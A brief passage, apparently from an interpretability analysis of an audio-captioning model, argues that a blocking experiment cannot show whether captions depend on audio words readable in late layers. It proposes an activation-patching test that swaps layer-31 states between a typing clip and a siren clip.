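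The words readable in the late layers could still matter for captions, because generated captions seem to draw on the audio in the final layers. But a block removes everything the audio positions could pass on, so it can't show that the caption depends on the readable name. A more specific test would insert the layer 31 states from a clip of typing at the audio positions of a clip of a siren, and check whether the caption changes from a siren to a keyboard.
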